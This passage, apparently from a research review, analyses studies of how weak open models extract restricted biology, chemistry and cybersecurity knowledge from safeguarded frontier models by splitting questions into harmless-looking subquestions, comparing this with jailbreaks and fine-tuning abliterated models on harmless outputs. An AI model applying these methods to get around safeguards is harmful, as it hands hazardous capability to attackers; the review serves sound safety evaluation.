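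To give this guarantee, the provider needs a list of the forbidden questions and their impermissible answers. It must also know the adversary's possible starting beliefs well enough to include them all in $\Phi$, and be able to calculate the most that any reply could reveal to an adversary with any of those beliefs. The guarantee covers only $k$ questions, and it assumes that the mechanism ignores earlier conversations, since the adversary can ask each question in a new one. The proofs also assume that the adversary updates beliefs correctly and gets each possible reply about as often as expected.

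Even with all of this, the proof of the bound has a gap. The measure counts only impermissible answers, but the last step of the proof sums over all answers. Suppose that Anna's assistant always recommends a museum guide for a trip to Rome, a food guide for Paris and a hiking guide for Oslo, but picks one of the three at random each time for Lisbon. A single recommendation leaves the probability of Lisbon at exactly 25%, so it leaks nothing. Two different recommendations prove that the destination is Lisbon. The recommendations are independent once the destination is fixed, so the bound allows almost no leakage from two of them, but the expected leakage is about 0.15.

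This counterexample works only if Anna's starting belief is the only one in $\Phi$. Someone who already leaned towards Rome could learn something from a single recommendation, so including their belief would raise $\epsilon$ and loosen the bound. The result may well hold for a broad enough $\Phi$, but the published proof doesn't establish that.

To show what a guarantee would cost, Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism borrowed from privacy research. The provider returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and a blank otherwise, where

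$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{worst expected leakage from one answer}},\; 1\right).$$

This also assumes that a blank reveals nothing. If a blank is also useless to honest users, they keep a fraction $t$ of the model's usefulness. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 0.3 on average and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.18 over six questions. If leakages add up, each answer may leak 0.03, so $t$ is 0.1 and nine out of ten replies are blank. No provider could sell that as a general assistant, but a provider that could recognise a few dangerous subjects could limit the mechanism to those.

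A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, so the paper also derives a limit for all mechanisms that meet the guarantee for a single question. It measures usefulness by how much an honest user learns about their own question from one reply:

$$I_{\text{user}} \le \epsilon + \inf_{q,\,p}\,\big(H_{q,p} + I^{\text{perm}}_{q,p}\big).$$

Here $H_{q,p}$ is how uncertain someone would still be about the honest question if they knew the answer to the forbidden question $q$, and $I^{\text{perm}}_{q,p}$ is how much the reply reveals about permissible answers to $q$. If the honest user needs the same fact as the adversary, $H_{q,p}$ is zero and the user can learn little beyond $\epsilon$. If the questions are unrelated, $H_{q,p}$ is large and the limit may not matter. The paper's abstract says that effective defences "inevitably incur safety-utility trade-offs", but the theorem shows a serious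 loss only where honest and harmful uses depend on the same knowledge.

Glukhov and colleagues hope for a change like the one in data privacy. Removing names from a dataset did not protect people, because a combination of harmless details could still identify them. Researchers then developed differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one person's data affects the result. The comparison helps explain the problem but is less encouraging about a solution. A statistician studying a population rarely needs any one person's record, so noise can hide the record and preserve the finding. But a biology student may need exactly the fact that an attacker needs, and noise that hides it from the attacker would also hide it from the student.

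A provider can at least partly control how much each response reveals. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) derived limits on how many queries an attack needs and found that attacks needed far fewer when the provider exposed more than the final answer.

### Small models questioning large ones

To test whether leakage happens in practice, Glukhov and colleagues had small models question larger, safeguarded ones. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept only questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged, so that asking directly would fail. This left 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions.

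The small model split the question into up to three subquestions, extracted the relevant part of each reply, wrote up to three more subquestions and then combined the answers to choose a final one. The safeguarded model saw only the subquestions, each in a separate conversation and through several filters. The small models were Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B. The safeguarded models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and two modified Llama models, one with extra refusal training and one trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

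Glukhov and colleagues compared splitting with an adapted version of PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model repeatedly rewrites its prompt to another. Both methods were limited to six queries. Splitting leaked more information than PAIR on average across the safeguarded models, and the filters flagged it less often.

The conference paper shows these results in charts. The preprint by Glukhov and colleagues gives numbers for a smaller version with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions and Llama 3.1 70B as the safeguarded model. The table shows mean leakage with standard errors.

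| Small model | Subject | Splitting | PAIR | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

Splitting did better in all four rows, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance. The preprint describes Llama 3.1 8B as safety-trained and Mistral 7B as not, so the attack didn't require an unrestricted model, at least for multiple-choice questions.

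In the conference paper, training the Llama model to forget hazardous knowledge cut its WMDP score from 66.0% to 37.5%, where guessing would give about 25%, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 82.4% to 76.0%. Splitting still worked about as well against it. A plausible reason is that the training removed the hazardous answers but left many of the ordinary facts from which the small model could work them out.

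Splitting failed on forbidden questions that ask for a single fact, because the small model could only repeat the question. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this is partly why splitting did worse on chemistry than on biology. On cybersecurity questions, the small model often left out context that the safeguarded model needed. The single-fact failures matter more for the theory, because better question-writing wouldn't fix them. Harmless questions can reveal forbidden knowledge only if someone can infer it from harmless facts.

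The experiment also lacks the single-model decomposition baseline that Jones and colleagues used. Glukhov and colleagues compare the small model's belief before and after the exchange, but they don't report what happens when the small model answers its own subquestions. Some of the measured leakage may therefore come from working through the problem in steps. The better results against PAIR don't rule this out, because PAIR doesn't break the question down in the same way.

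### Starting beliefs and finished harm

Leakage depends on what the adversary believed beforehand, which a provider can't observe. Going from 50% to 90% confidence in the right answer counts as a leakage of 0.53, while going from 1% to 90% counts as 4.05, although both adversaries end up equally sure. In one of the paper's biology examples, Mistral 7B initially assigned 84% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one, and finished with 98.5% on the right one. Much of that large gain came from correcting the small model's mistake, which a textbook might have done as well.

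Glukhov and colleagues describe their measure as capturing the marginal risk of the safeguarded model. But their only baseline is the information already in the small model, while people deciding whether to release a model also have to consider what the same person could have learned from search engines, books and other models. Giving the small model access to a search engine before measuring its starting belief would come closer to that comparison.

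The formal guarantee covers unknown beliefs by using the worst case in $\Phi$, so the provider has to choose how wide to make the set. A wide $\Phi$ will usually include someone who would learn a lot from an ordinary answer, which increases the number of blanks, but if $\Phi$ is narrow, the system can seem safer than it is. Suppose Anna gives Lisbon only a 1% chance and the replies then convince her completely. Her actual leakage is 4.6, but she considered such replies so unlikely that her expected leakage is less than 0.05. A provider that prepared only for people like her could meet a strict limit and still tell them the answer.

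The multiple-choice format probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. The small model only has to pick the correct answer from the options, whereas a real attacker has to come up with it. Glukhov and colleagues also note that domain experts didn't consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous.

An attacker with a correct and dangerous belief may still need materials, practical skill and many other correct answers before they can cause harm, so a gain on one question is weak evidence of whether they could complete the whole task. Jones and colleagues' graders at least judged finished outputs. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), a later study of splitting tasks across conversations, calls for expert review before anyone uses its scores as evidence of real-world harmful capability, and makes no claim about how common such attacks are.

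## Measuring the gain on biology and cybersecurity questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on WMDP, a set of questions that frontier models almost never refuse. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that frontier models refuse and weak models can't answer, so that a pair's success would show help the attacker couldn't get from either model alone. They built an automated pipeline to produce such questions and called the result Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), because it also tests whether a provider can detect such an attacker across many requests.

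### Why older benchmarks show no gain

Most safety benchmarks test whether an attack can make a model give a harmful answer. This is a sensible way to evaluate refusals, but a poor way to measure uplift if the attacker could have got the same answer more easily elsewhere.

Some benchmarks are so easy that a frontier model can add little. Many use requests whose answers are readily available on the web, and open-weight models have largely solved even the harder tasks in HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

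Other questions, such as those in WMDP and difficult maths problems, are hard enough, but strong models don't refuse them. An attacker can ask the strong model directly, so they have no reason to use a second model. Brown and colleagues searched difficult maths problems and standard jailbreaking requests for questions that were both hard and refused, and found none.

They also use this point against Glukhov and colleagues, calling WMDP a poor proxy for misuse. The criticism is only partly fair. In Glukhov and colleagues' setup, safety filters would have blocked the direct questions, so their experiment describes a provider with stricter filters than those on the frontier models Brown and colleagues tested. It is still a valid test of whether harmless answers can be combined to answer a harmful question, but it doesn't show whether an attacker needs to split questions for the models people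 actually use.

### Three filters

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the candidate questions, using WMDP questions as a starting point. Each had four possible answers. To enter the benchmark, a candidate had to pass three filters:

- **Correctness.** Strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on an answer, which became the answer key.
- **Harmfulness.** Safeguarded models had to refuse the question.
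- **Difficulty.** A weak open model, Qwen2.5 7B, had to get it wrong.

Together, the filters keep only questions on which pairing has room to help.

Brown and colleagues report narrowing 4,800 candidates to 50 biology questions, although the three rounds of writing they describe add up to 7,500. On either count, only about 1% of the candidates made it into the benchmark. The first round produced 3,000 candidates, of which 15 survived. For the second, they identified ten plausibly harmful topics that the first set had missed, and 26 of 2,000 candidates survived. The last round added 16 from 2,500. They then dropped the seven questions most similar to others, which left 50.

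Because of this low yield, the 50 questions are not representative of what an attacker would ask. If an attacker's questions resembled the original candidates, a weak model could answer some, a frontier model would answer others without being tricked, and some would have no agreed answer. The benchmark measures how much pairing helps on the small remainder, where it could matter most. That remainder may well include the most dangerous questions, since providers presumably try hardest to make their models refuse those. But a 50% success rate on it doesn't mean that pairing helps with half of what an attacker would ask.

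### The attack and the uplift formula

The attack resembles the one that Glukhov and colleagues used. The weak model $W$ turns the full question $X$ into related questions $X_i$, the strong model $S$ answers each one without seeing the original, and $W$ uses the answers $Y_i$ to choose a final answer $Y$:

$$X \xrightarrow{W} \{X_i\} \xrightarrow{S} \{Y_i\} \xrightarrow{W} Y.$$

If $A$ stands for accuracy, the misuse uplift is:

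$$\text{misuse uplift} = A(W + S) - A(W).$$

The same formula works for a jailbreak if the jailbreak's accuracy replaces $A(W + S)$, so the two methods can be compared directly. Jones and colleagues' experiments did not allow this comparison. The formula also counts only correct answers, whereas many older evaluations count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Jailbroken models often give vague or wrong answers, which are of little use to an attacker.

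Brown and colleagues compared splitting with several published jailbreaks, some using a single prompt and others a longer conversation. Every method could call the strong model at most 12 times.

### Results on biology

The results are clearest for GPT-5, which answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, while splitting the work with Qwen2.5 7B raised it to 45.3%.

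Brown and colleagues then trained the small model to write better subquestions, and the score rose to 50.6%. The training examples were 700 harmless exam questions that o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, had split into parts. For a question about whether pupils in a computer class are quiet, noisy, happy or sad, o3-mini's first steps were to identify what the pupils are doing and whether the missing word describes their volume or their mood. Because the questions were harmless, o3-mini had no reason to refuse.

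The extra 5.3 points are fewer than three questions out of 50, so this gain could be chance. But training the splitter also helped with every other strong model except o3-mini, which makes a real effect more likely. When the small model answered its own subquestions, training made almost no difference. With nine subquestions, for example, it scored 33.2% before training and 32.4% afterwards. Any improvement therefore came from getting more useful information out of the strong model, not from making the small model better at biology.

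Those scores also provide the single-model decomposition baseline that Glukhov and colleagues lacked. Qwen2.5 7B scored no better than chance (about 25% with four options) when it answered the benchmark questions directly. When it split each question and answered every part itself, it scored at most 33.2%. The misuse uplift for the pair with GPT-5 is therefore about 26 points with the trained splitter and 20 with the untrained one. Over the better single-model result, the pair's gains are about 17 and 12 points.

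Another experiment supports the conclusion that the strong model matters. Brown and colleagues paired Mixtral 8x22B, a larger open model, with GPT-4.1 and varied the number of subquestions. Accuracy rose steadily with more subquestions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but adding more didn't help when Mixtral answered them itself.

### Why splitting has its largest lead where refusals are strongest

Splitting had a smaller advantage over jailbreaks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini than with GPT-5, and the best method depended on the model. o3-mini routinely answered the harmful questions when asked directly, so splitting could not help much. Whether a question is refused also depends on the model, so a benchmark of questions that one model refuses may contain questions that another will answer.

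A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the strong model answers correctly with probability $a$ when it is willing, and refuses a fraction $r$ of the questions. Asking directly then succeeds with probability $(1-r)a$. Splitting succeeds with some probability $d$, which depends little on $r$ because the strong model sees only harmless-looking questions. Splitting is the better method when

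$$r > 1 - \frac{d}{a}.$$

If $a$ is 90% and $d$ is 50%, splitting scores higher than asking directly once the model refuses more than 44% of the questions. If the model refuses nothing, asking directly scores 40 percentage points higher. A jailbreak falls between these cases because it runs into every refusal but gets past some of them.

Using WMDP biology questions, which the strong model answered willingly, Brown and colleagues confirmed that splitting a question consistently scores lower than asking it directly when the model doesn't refuse. This is unsurprising, since the strong model never sees the whole problem and a weaker model has to combine the answers. The result rules out the explanation that splitting helps just by making models think harder. On refused questions, the gain comes from reaching knowledge that the strong model would otherwise withhold.

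A large lead over jailbreaks doesn't by itself mean that a model is more dangerous in a pair. If a developer improves only the model's refusals, jailbreaks work less well while splitting works as well as before, so the lead grows even though the attacker is no better off. For GPT-5, the 50.6% for splitting is therefore more relevant than the gap between it and the 18.7% for jailbreaks.

The size of the lead may also depend on the limit of 12 calls. Giving both methods the same limit is fair in one sense, but many jailbreaks work by retrying until one attempt succeeds, and a patient attacker would not stop at 12. Splitting also improves with more calls, so it isn't clear which method a larger budget would favour. The comparison may also be out of date. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance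 by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6.

An attacker can also combine splitting with jailbreaking, since the safeguarded model sometimes refuses a subquestion that was supposed to look harmless. Brown and colleagues tested this on 126 easier biology questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model. Splitting alone scored 84%, and jailbreaking the refused subquestions raised that to 87%, a difference of about four questions. A version of Llama with its refusals removed did better than either. This is consistent with the strong model's knowledge setting an approximate limit on what splitting can achieve.

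### A smaller gain on cybersecurity

The cybersecurity set contains only 15 questions, so each question is worth almost 7 percentage points. Splitting with Qwen2.5 7B still produced uplift, but generally less than in biology.

Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals, which were much rarer for cybersecurity questions in every model. Fewer refusals explain why splitting had less of an advantage over asking the strong model directly, but not why misuse uplift was smaller, because uplift compares the pair with the weak model and doesn't use the strong model's direct score. If anything, fewer refusals should increase uplift, since the strong model should answer more of the subquestions.

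Another possible explanation is the lost context that Glukhov and colleagues noticed on cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues told the splitter to repeat all the relevant context in every subquestion, but a 7-billion-parameter model may not do this reliably. With only 15 questions, the difference between the subjects could also be partly due to chance.

### Guessing and the four options

GPT-5's direct score of 1.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Even the best jailbreak scored below 25%.

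This makes the comparison unfair to jailbreaks. In the splitting attack, the unrestricted model always gives the final answer and can guess if the strong model's answers don't help. A jailbreaker could also guess after a refusal. The table shows the highest score each method could reach if every failure were a refusal and the attacker then guessed.

| Attack on GPT-5 | Reported score | Highest possible score with guessing |
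|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 1.3% | 26.0% |
| Best jailbreak | 18.7% | 39.0% |
| Splitting, untrained | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Splitting, trained | 50.6% | 50.6% |

Splitting still beats jailbreaking, but possibly by as little as 6 points without training and 12 with it, compared with 27 and 32 in the reported scores. The true lead in each case is probably between the two figures, since some failed jailbreaks will have produced wrong answers instead of refusals. For a score near 50%, the choice of 50 questions alone adds an error of about 7 points, so a 6-point lead would not be convincing.

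Guessing also inflates the pair's own score. If the pair answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks one of four options at random on the rest, a score of 50.6% means that it answered about 34% of the questions without guessing.

The chance level may be higher than 25% if the answer options give clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct for 42% of WMDP's biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a stronger test, in which three models saw only the answer options. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set, whereas three independent guessers would all be right less than 2% of the time.

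BSD's questions are new, but GPT-4.1 wrote them from WMDP examples and could have copied clues that give away the answer, such as making the correct option the longest. The difficulty filter should have removed many of these clues, since it would have dropped any question that Qwen2.5 7B could solve by picking the longest option. It wouldn't have removed subtler clues that only a stronger model can use. Testing each model on the options without the question would show how much the clues affect scores.

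More seriously, the options help the weak model decide what to ask. Suppose the question is which of Verdi, Puccini, Rossini and Brahms never wrote an opera. The weak model can ask for a list of each man's operas and pick the one with none. Without the options, it would have to think of Brahms before it could ask about him. Brown and colleagues gave the weak model the options and suggested that it might use them, but an attacker with an open question would have no options to give it.

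### An answer key set by models

Few experts can write answer keys for dangerous biology, and asking them about thousands of candidate questions would be slow and expensive, so Brown and colleagues relied on agreement among models instead. As a precedent, they cite *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. Unlike newly written questions, those benchmarks already had answers to check.

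Agreement between models is good evidence that an answer is correct only if the models make different mistakes, and often they don't. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which makes an answer key that depends on strong models less reliable.

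Complete agreement on a wrong answer is much rarer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found one question where all 37 chose the same wrong answer and six more where 36 did. At that rate, 7,500 candidates would include about four such errors, which is not negligible when only 50 questions survived.

The difficulty filter also makes wrong answer keys more common in the final set. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. The weak model gets 80% of the other 980 right, so the filter removes 784 and keeps 196. If the model's answers differ from all 20 wrong keys, including on questions where it knows the right answer, the filter keeps all 20. The share of wrong keys then rises from 2% to about 9%.

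Such errors could create false uplift. If the strong model shares the misconception behind a wrong answer key, its answers may lead the weak model to the wrong option. The benchmark would count this as a success, even though the attacker has become more confident of something false. This probably doesn't explain most of the measured gain, but even five such questions would add 10 percentage points. Domain experts could check 50 answer keys with fairly little effort.

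### The choice of a weak partner

The weak model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored poorly because Brown and colleagues built the test from questions it had already got wrong. Some of those wrong answers may have been bad luck, and the model might answer those questions correctly on a second attempt without help. This is another reason to compare the pair's score with the 33.2% that Qwen reached by splitting questions on its own.

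Selecting questions that the weak model fails makes sense, since uplift can appear only on those questions. But "too hard for weak models" then means too hard for one particular 7-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues justify the threat model by saying that open models have historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months. Many open models available to an attacker are far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter one.

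They therefore also tested four stronger open models as partners, each with six subquestions and no special training. Qwen2.5-72B is a larger version of the original partner, and Qwen3-235B is a newer model from the same developer, Alibaba. The others are Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. The table gives scores in percent on the biology questions, with uplift in percentage points over the open model alone. Kimi K2's solo score and its uplift with GPT-5 are calculated from its other results.

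| Open partner | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73 ± 6 | 73 ± 2 | 0 ± 6 | 85 ± 2 | 12 ± 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 ± 4 | 78 ± 3 | 10 ± 5 | 88 ± 2 | 20 ± 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 ± 2 | 26 | 83 ± 2 | 33 ± 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 ± 4 | 71 ± 3 | 37 ± 5 | 81 ± 2 | 47 ± 4 |

In the first column, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% with no help from a frontier model, well above the 50.6% that the smaller Qwen model reached with help from GPT-5. An attacker who could run the larger model would therefore do better to use it alone than to combine the smaller one with GPT-5. Glukhov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as one of the models in the safeguarded role, so whether a model counts as strong depends a great deal on what the tester compares it with.

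Brown and colleagues describe the uplift for these partners as generally more modest than for Qwen2.5 7B, but still significant. For the two Qwen models, it ranged from nothing measurable to 10 points with GPT-5, and from 12 to 20 points with Gemini 2.5, Google's frontier model at the time. The figures for Kimi K2 and Llama are much larger, but Brown and colleagues say that those models' direct scores were low partly because the models refused questions, so they weren't fully unrestricted. An attacker could remove the refusals, which would probably raise the scores in the "Alone" column and shrink the uplift.

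Llama may also have refused less when combining related answers than when given only the harmful question. Jones and colleagues saw this with Claude 3 Haiku, whose refusals fell sharply after it had solved related harmless tasks. Having each of these models answer its own subquestions would separate that effect from the frontier model's contribution.

The frontier model generally contributed less when paired with the stronger partners, but the attacker got more correct answers. All four partners reached at least 71% with GPT-5, although Brown and colleagues had spent less time tuning the attack for them and expected further work to raise the scores.

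Every partner scored 7 to 12 points higher with Gemini 2.5 than with GPT-5. Gemini may have answered more of the subquestions, or given more detailed answers. If so, a provider has some influence over how much its model contributes, even when each question looks harmless.

The 7-billion-parameter partner is still realistic for some attackers. Many of the unrestricted models that 10a Labs counted are about this small, and the stronger partners need expensive hardware or rented servers. For someone limited to such a model, the relevant gain is the roughly 17 points from adding GPT-5. A better-equipped attacker would start from a much higher score and have less to gain.

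## Training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers

In the experiments described so far, the attacker needs the safeguarded model for every new harmful task. The attacker can avoid this by training an open model on the safeguarded model's harmless answers and then using the open model alone. Jack Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, published in January 2026. Four of the six researchers worked at Anthropic, including Erik Jones, who had led the earlier study on combinations of safe models.

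### How the experiment worked

Kaunismaa and colleagues collected a frontier model's answers to harmless questions in a scientific field related to the harmful tasks. They then used these answers to train open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed by abliteration. They gave the trained models eight restricted chemistry tasks that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to test filters against such requests. In most experiments, the frontier model (the "teacher") was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

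A jailbroken Claude also screened the main training material, and the researchers dropped anything it rated too useful for the harmful purpose. If this screening worked, the open models learned only from harmless answers, and Anthropic couldn't have prevented the gain by getting better at recognising harmful requests.

In the sonnet example, the rude poet would study many of the good poet's polite sonnets until it could keep a metre, then write the insults without help. The good poet would never see any part of the insulting poem. The attacker could also give the trained model to people who wouldn't have known how to train it. But training a large model takes more skill and better equipment than prompting two existing ones.

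### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as the share of a gap between two models. Let $m(W)$ be the weak model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score after training, and $m(S)$ the strong model's score. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Suppose an open model scores 20 out of 100 on a set of baking questions and a frontier model scores 70. If training on the frontier model's answers raises the open model's score to 40, it has recovered 20 points of the 50-point gap, or 40%. A negative percentage would mean that training lowered the open model's score.

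The percentage of the gap recovered doesn't show which open model gained the most, because the size of the gap varies between models. If another open model starts at 60 and reaches 64, it has also recovered 40% of the gap but gained only 4 points.

The measure comes from research on the opposite situation, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the upper reference in that research is the same strong model trained on correct answers, so 100% means that weak supervision worked as well as correct answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) says the measure is invalid if the weak model already outscores the upper reference.

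For the chemistry tasks, the upper reference was a different model, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So an open model can recover more than 100% of the gap if it learns from a teacher better than that version of Claude.

### Gains from the original teacher

Of the four open models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most of the gap (38.8%), and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, recovered the least (24.7%). The smaller model probably started further behind Claude, so its gain in points may have been closer to the larger model's than its percentage was.

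Kaunismaa and colleagues used two baselines to check whether the frontier model was necessary. In the first, each open model wrote its own training questions and answers. This corresponds to the single-model decomposition baseline in Jones and colleagues' experiments. In the second, the open models trained on high-school to undergraduate chemistry textbooks. Training on either baseline's data improved the models slightly or made them worse.

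The self-training result is good evidence that the teacher matters. The textbook result is less convincing as a measure of what an attacker could learn from public sources. The textbooks contained almost 50% more text than Claude's answers, so a lack of material doesn't explain the difference. But training on textbook prose doesn't teach a model to answer questions, and introductory textbooks are less detailed than answers written on request. The researchers also briefly tried turning the textbooks into questions and answers. This makes the format more comparable, but the content is no more advanced.

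It isn't clear how much the training taught the open models and how much it brought out what they already knew. On some tasks, scores kept rising with more training data, up to the largest dataset, which suggests the models were learning something new. On other tasks, scores levelled off after a small fraction of the data. A small set of examples can't contain much chemistry, so on those tasks the models may mainly have learned to use their existing knowledge better.

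### A newer teacher

When Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap. They still measured the gap against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure does not show how close Llama came to Opus. In the baking example, recovering 71% of the gap would give the open model about 55.5 points. If the newer frontier model scored 90, the open model would have recovered only 51% of the gap to it.

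The results also varied widely between the eight tasks. On one, the trained Llama recovered about 180% of the gap, so it did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 71.1% is a plain average that includes this result, the other seven tasks averaged about 56%.

A task on which the two original models score almost the same can distort such an average. Suppose the open model goes from 20 to 30 on one task, where the reference model scores 70, and from 60 to 69 on another, where the reference model scores 65. The shares of the gap recovered are 20% and 180%, which average 100%. But the open model has gained 19 points in total, while the original gaps totaled 55. Results in points for each task would be easier to interpret.

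The direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size. The same Llama model scored higher with each successive teacher in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI model families. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, Claude 3 Sonnet helped the weak models no more than Haiku did. One possible reason is that a better model can improve more on detailed chemistry answers than on those ordinary programs.

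It also means that a test at release can't show how dangerous an open model will become. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with the training methods available in August 2025. Someone who repeated the test later could train gpt-oss on answers from a better teacher model and might end up with a more dangerous model.

### Training on more distant fields

The gain depended heavily on how similar the harmless training material was to the restricted tasks. The table gives the average gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B, with standard errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the teacher in every case.

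| Field of the harmless answers | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Closest field | 33.7 ± 3.6 |
| Same branch of chemistry, less closely related | 28.6 ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9 ± 4.1 |
| Another branch of chemistry, first dataset | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| Another branch of chemistry, second dataset | 7.4 ± 3.4 |

The figure for the closest field is lower than the 38.8% reported earlier because it comes from a different set of harmless answers.

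Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the open model learned more than the style of a frontier model. Answers in the distant fields had similar length and formatting, so imitating style alone should have produced similar gains. This is a good argument that most of the effect depends on the subject. But training on the more distant fields still gave gains of 7% to 17%, so some of the 33.7% gain may come from general habits, such as giving more detail or organising answers better.

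The pattern is somewhat encouraging for providers, since they might only have to restrict a narrow area of harmless knowledge. That area would still include much that students and working chemists need, so the trade-off Glukhov and colleagues described would remain.

### How much the safeguards helped

To estimate how much refusals limit an attacker, the researchers also trained Llama on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers from the closest field. Restricting the attacker to harmless answers reduced the gain by 17 percentage points, or about a third. Adding a filter on the frontier model's outputs did not remove the effect.

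The reduction of a third probably understates the value of the safeguards. The harmful training data excluded any answer that mentioned a substance from the eight test tasks, so that the test would measure learning rather than copying. An attacker using a model with no refusals would have no reason to exclude those answers.

More importantly, such an attacker wouldn't need to train anything. They could give the eight tasks directly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and get its full performance, which is 100% on this scale by definition. An attacker who was refused and had to train an open model instead closed 34% to 39% of the gap. The safeguards therefore look much more useful when the alternative is an unrestricted frontier model than when it is a different set of training data.

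The researchers obtained the reference scores in this comparison by jailbreaking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who could do the same would have done better on average with the jailbroken model than with a Llama trained on answers from either teacher, so the training gave no uplift over a successful jailbreak by the measure used for pairs. Training matters for attackers who can't jailbreak a frontier model, and their number should grow if developers make jailbreaks harder.

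Progress in frontier models also had a larger effect than the safeguards. Training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 32 more points of the gap, almost twice the 17-point difference between harmful and harmless data. Opus's harmless answers even produced a better result than Sonnet's harmful ones.

### How far to trust the grades

Grading is difficult because a single mistake can make a long set of instructions useless. The earlier Anthropic work used rubrics that counted expected technical terms, but an answer can contain all the right terms and still put the steps in an impossible order. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted serious mistakes in good answers, the rubrics detected only 10.5% of the mistakes.

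They therefore developed another method, the "anchored comparison". A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with several reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and scored it from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the references. All the percentages given so far use this method. With the rubrics, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap instead of 38.8%, a difference due only to the choice of measure.

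Specialists in chemical weapons compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. The anchored comparison matched the specialists' preference in 88% of cases, and the rubrics matched it in 75%. Always choosing the longer answer matched it in 72%. Length is therefore a concern, and the researchers kept the answers to similar lengths in all but one of their experiments.

Agreement of 88% is high, but it covers only judgments about which of two answers is better. The pairs came from models of quite different ability, so many may have had an obvious winner, and the better answer in a pair can still be useless. When the researchers tested the new method on planted mistakes, it lowered the score for only about half of them. A trained model that learned Claude's confident, detailed style faster than its accuracy could therefore score higher than it should.

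As another check, the researchers compared the models' answers with expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry from a journal. In the anchored comparison, the journal procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. This is somewhat reassuring, because the comparison clearly scored reliable instructions above fluent ones, while the rubrics rated the journal procedures well below Claude's answers.

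Claude, the reference model, fell well short of the published procedures on that test. If Llama recovered 38.8% of its gap to Claude there, it would score about 1.5. This is only an illustration because the restricted tasks are different, but a model that recovers much of the gap to an imperfect model may still not produce instructions that work.

Success can also be far from proportional to an average quality score. Suppose a cake recipe has ten steps and fails if any step is wrong. The weak model gets each step right 70% of the time, the strong model 95%, and the trained model 80%. Measured by single steps, training has recovered 40% of the gap. But if mistakes are independent, the chance of a recipe with no errors is 3% for the weak model, 60% for the strong model and 11% for the trained model, so training has recovered only about 14% of the gap in working recipes. With other numbers the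 bias could go the other way, particularly once the trained model rarely makes mistakes.

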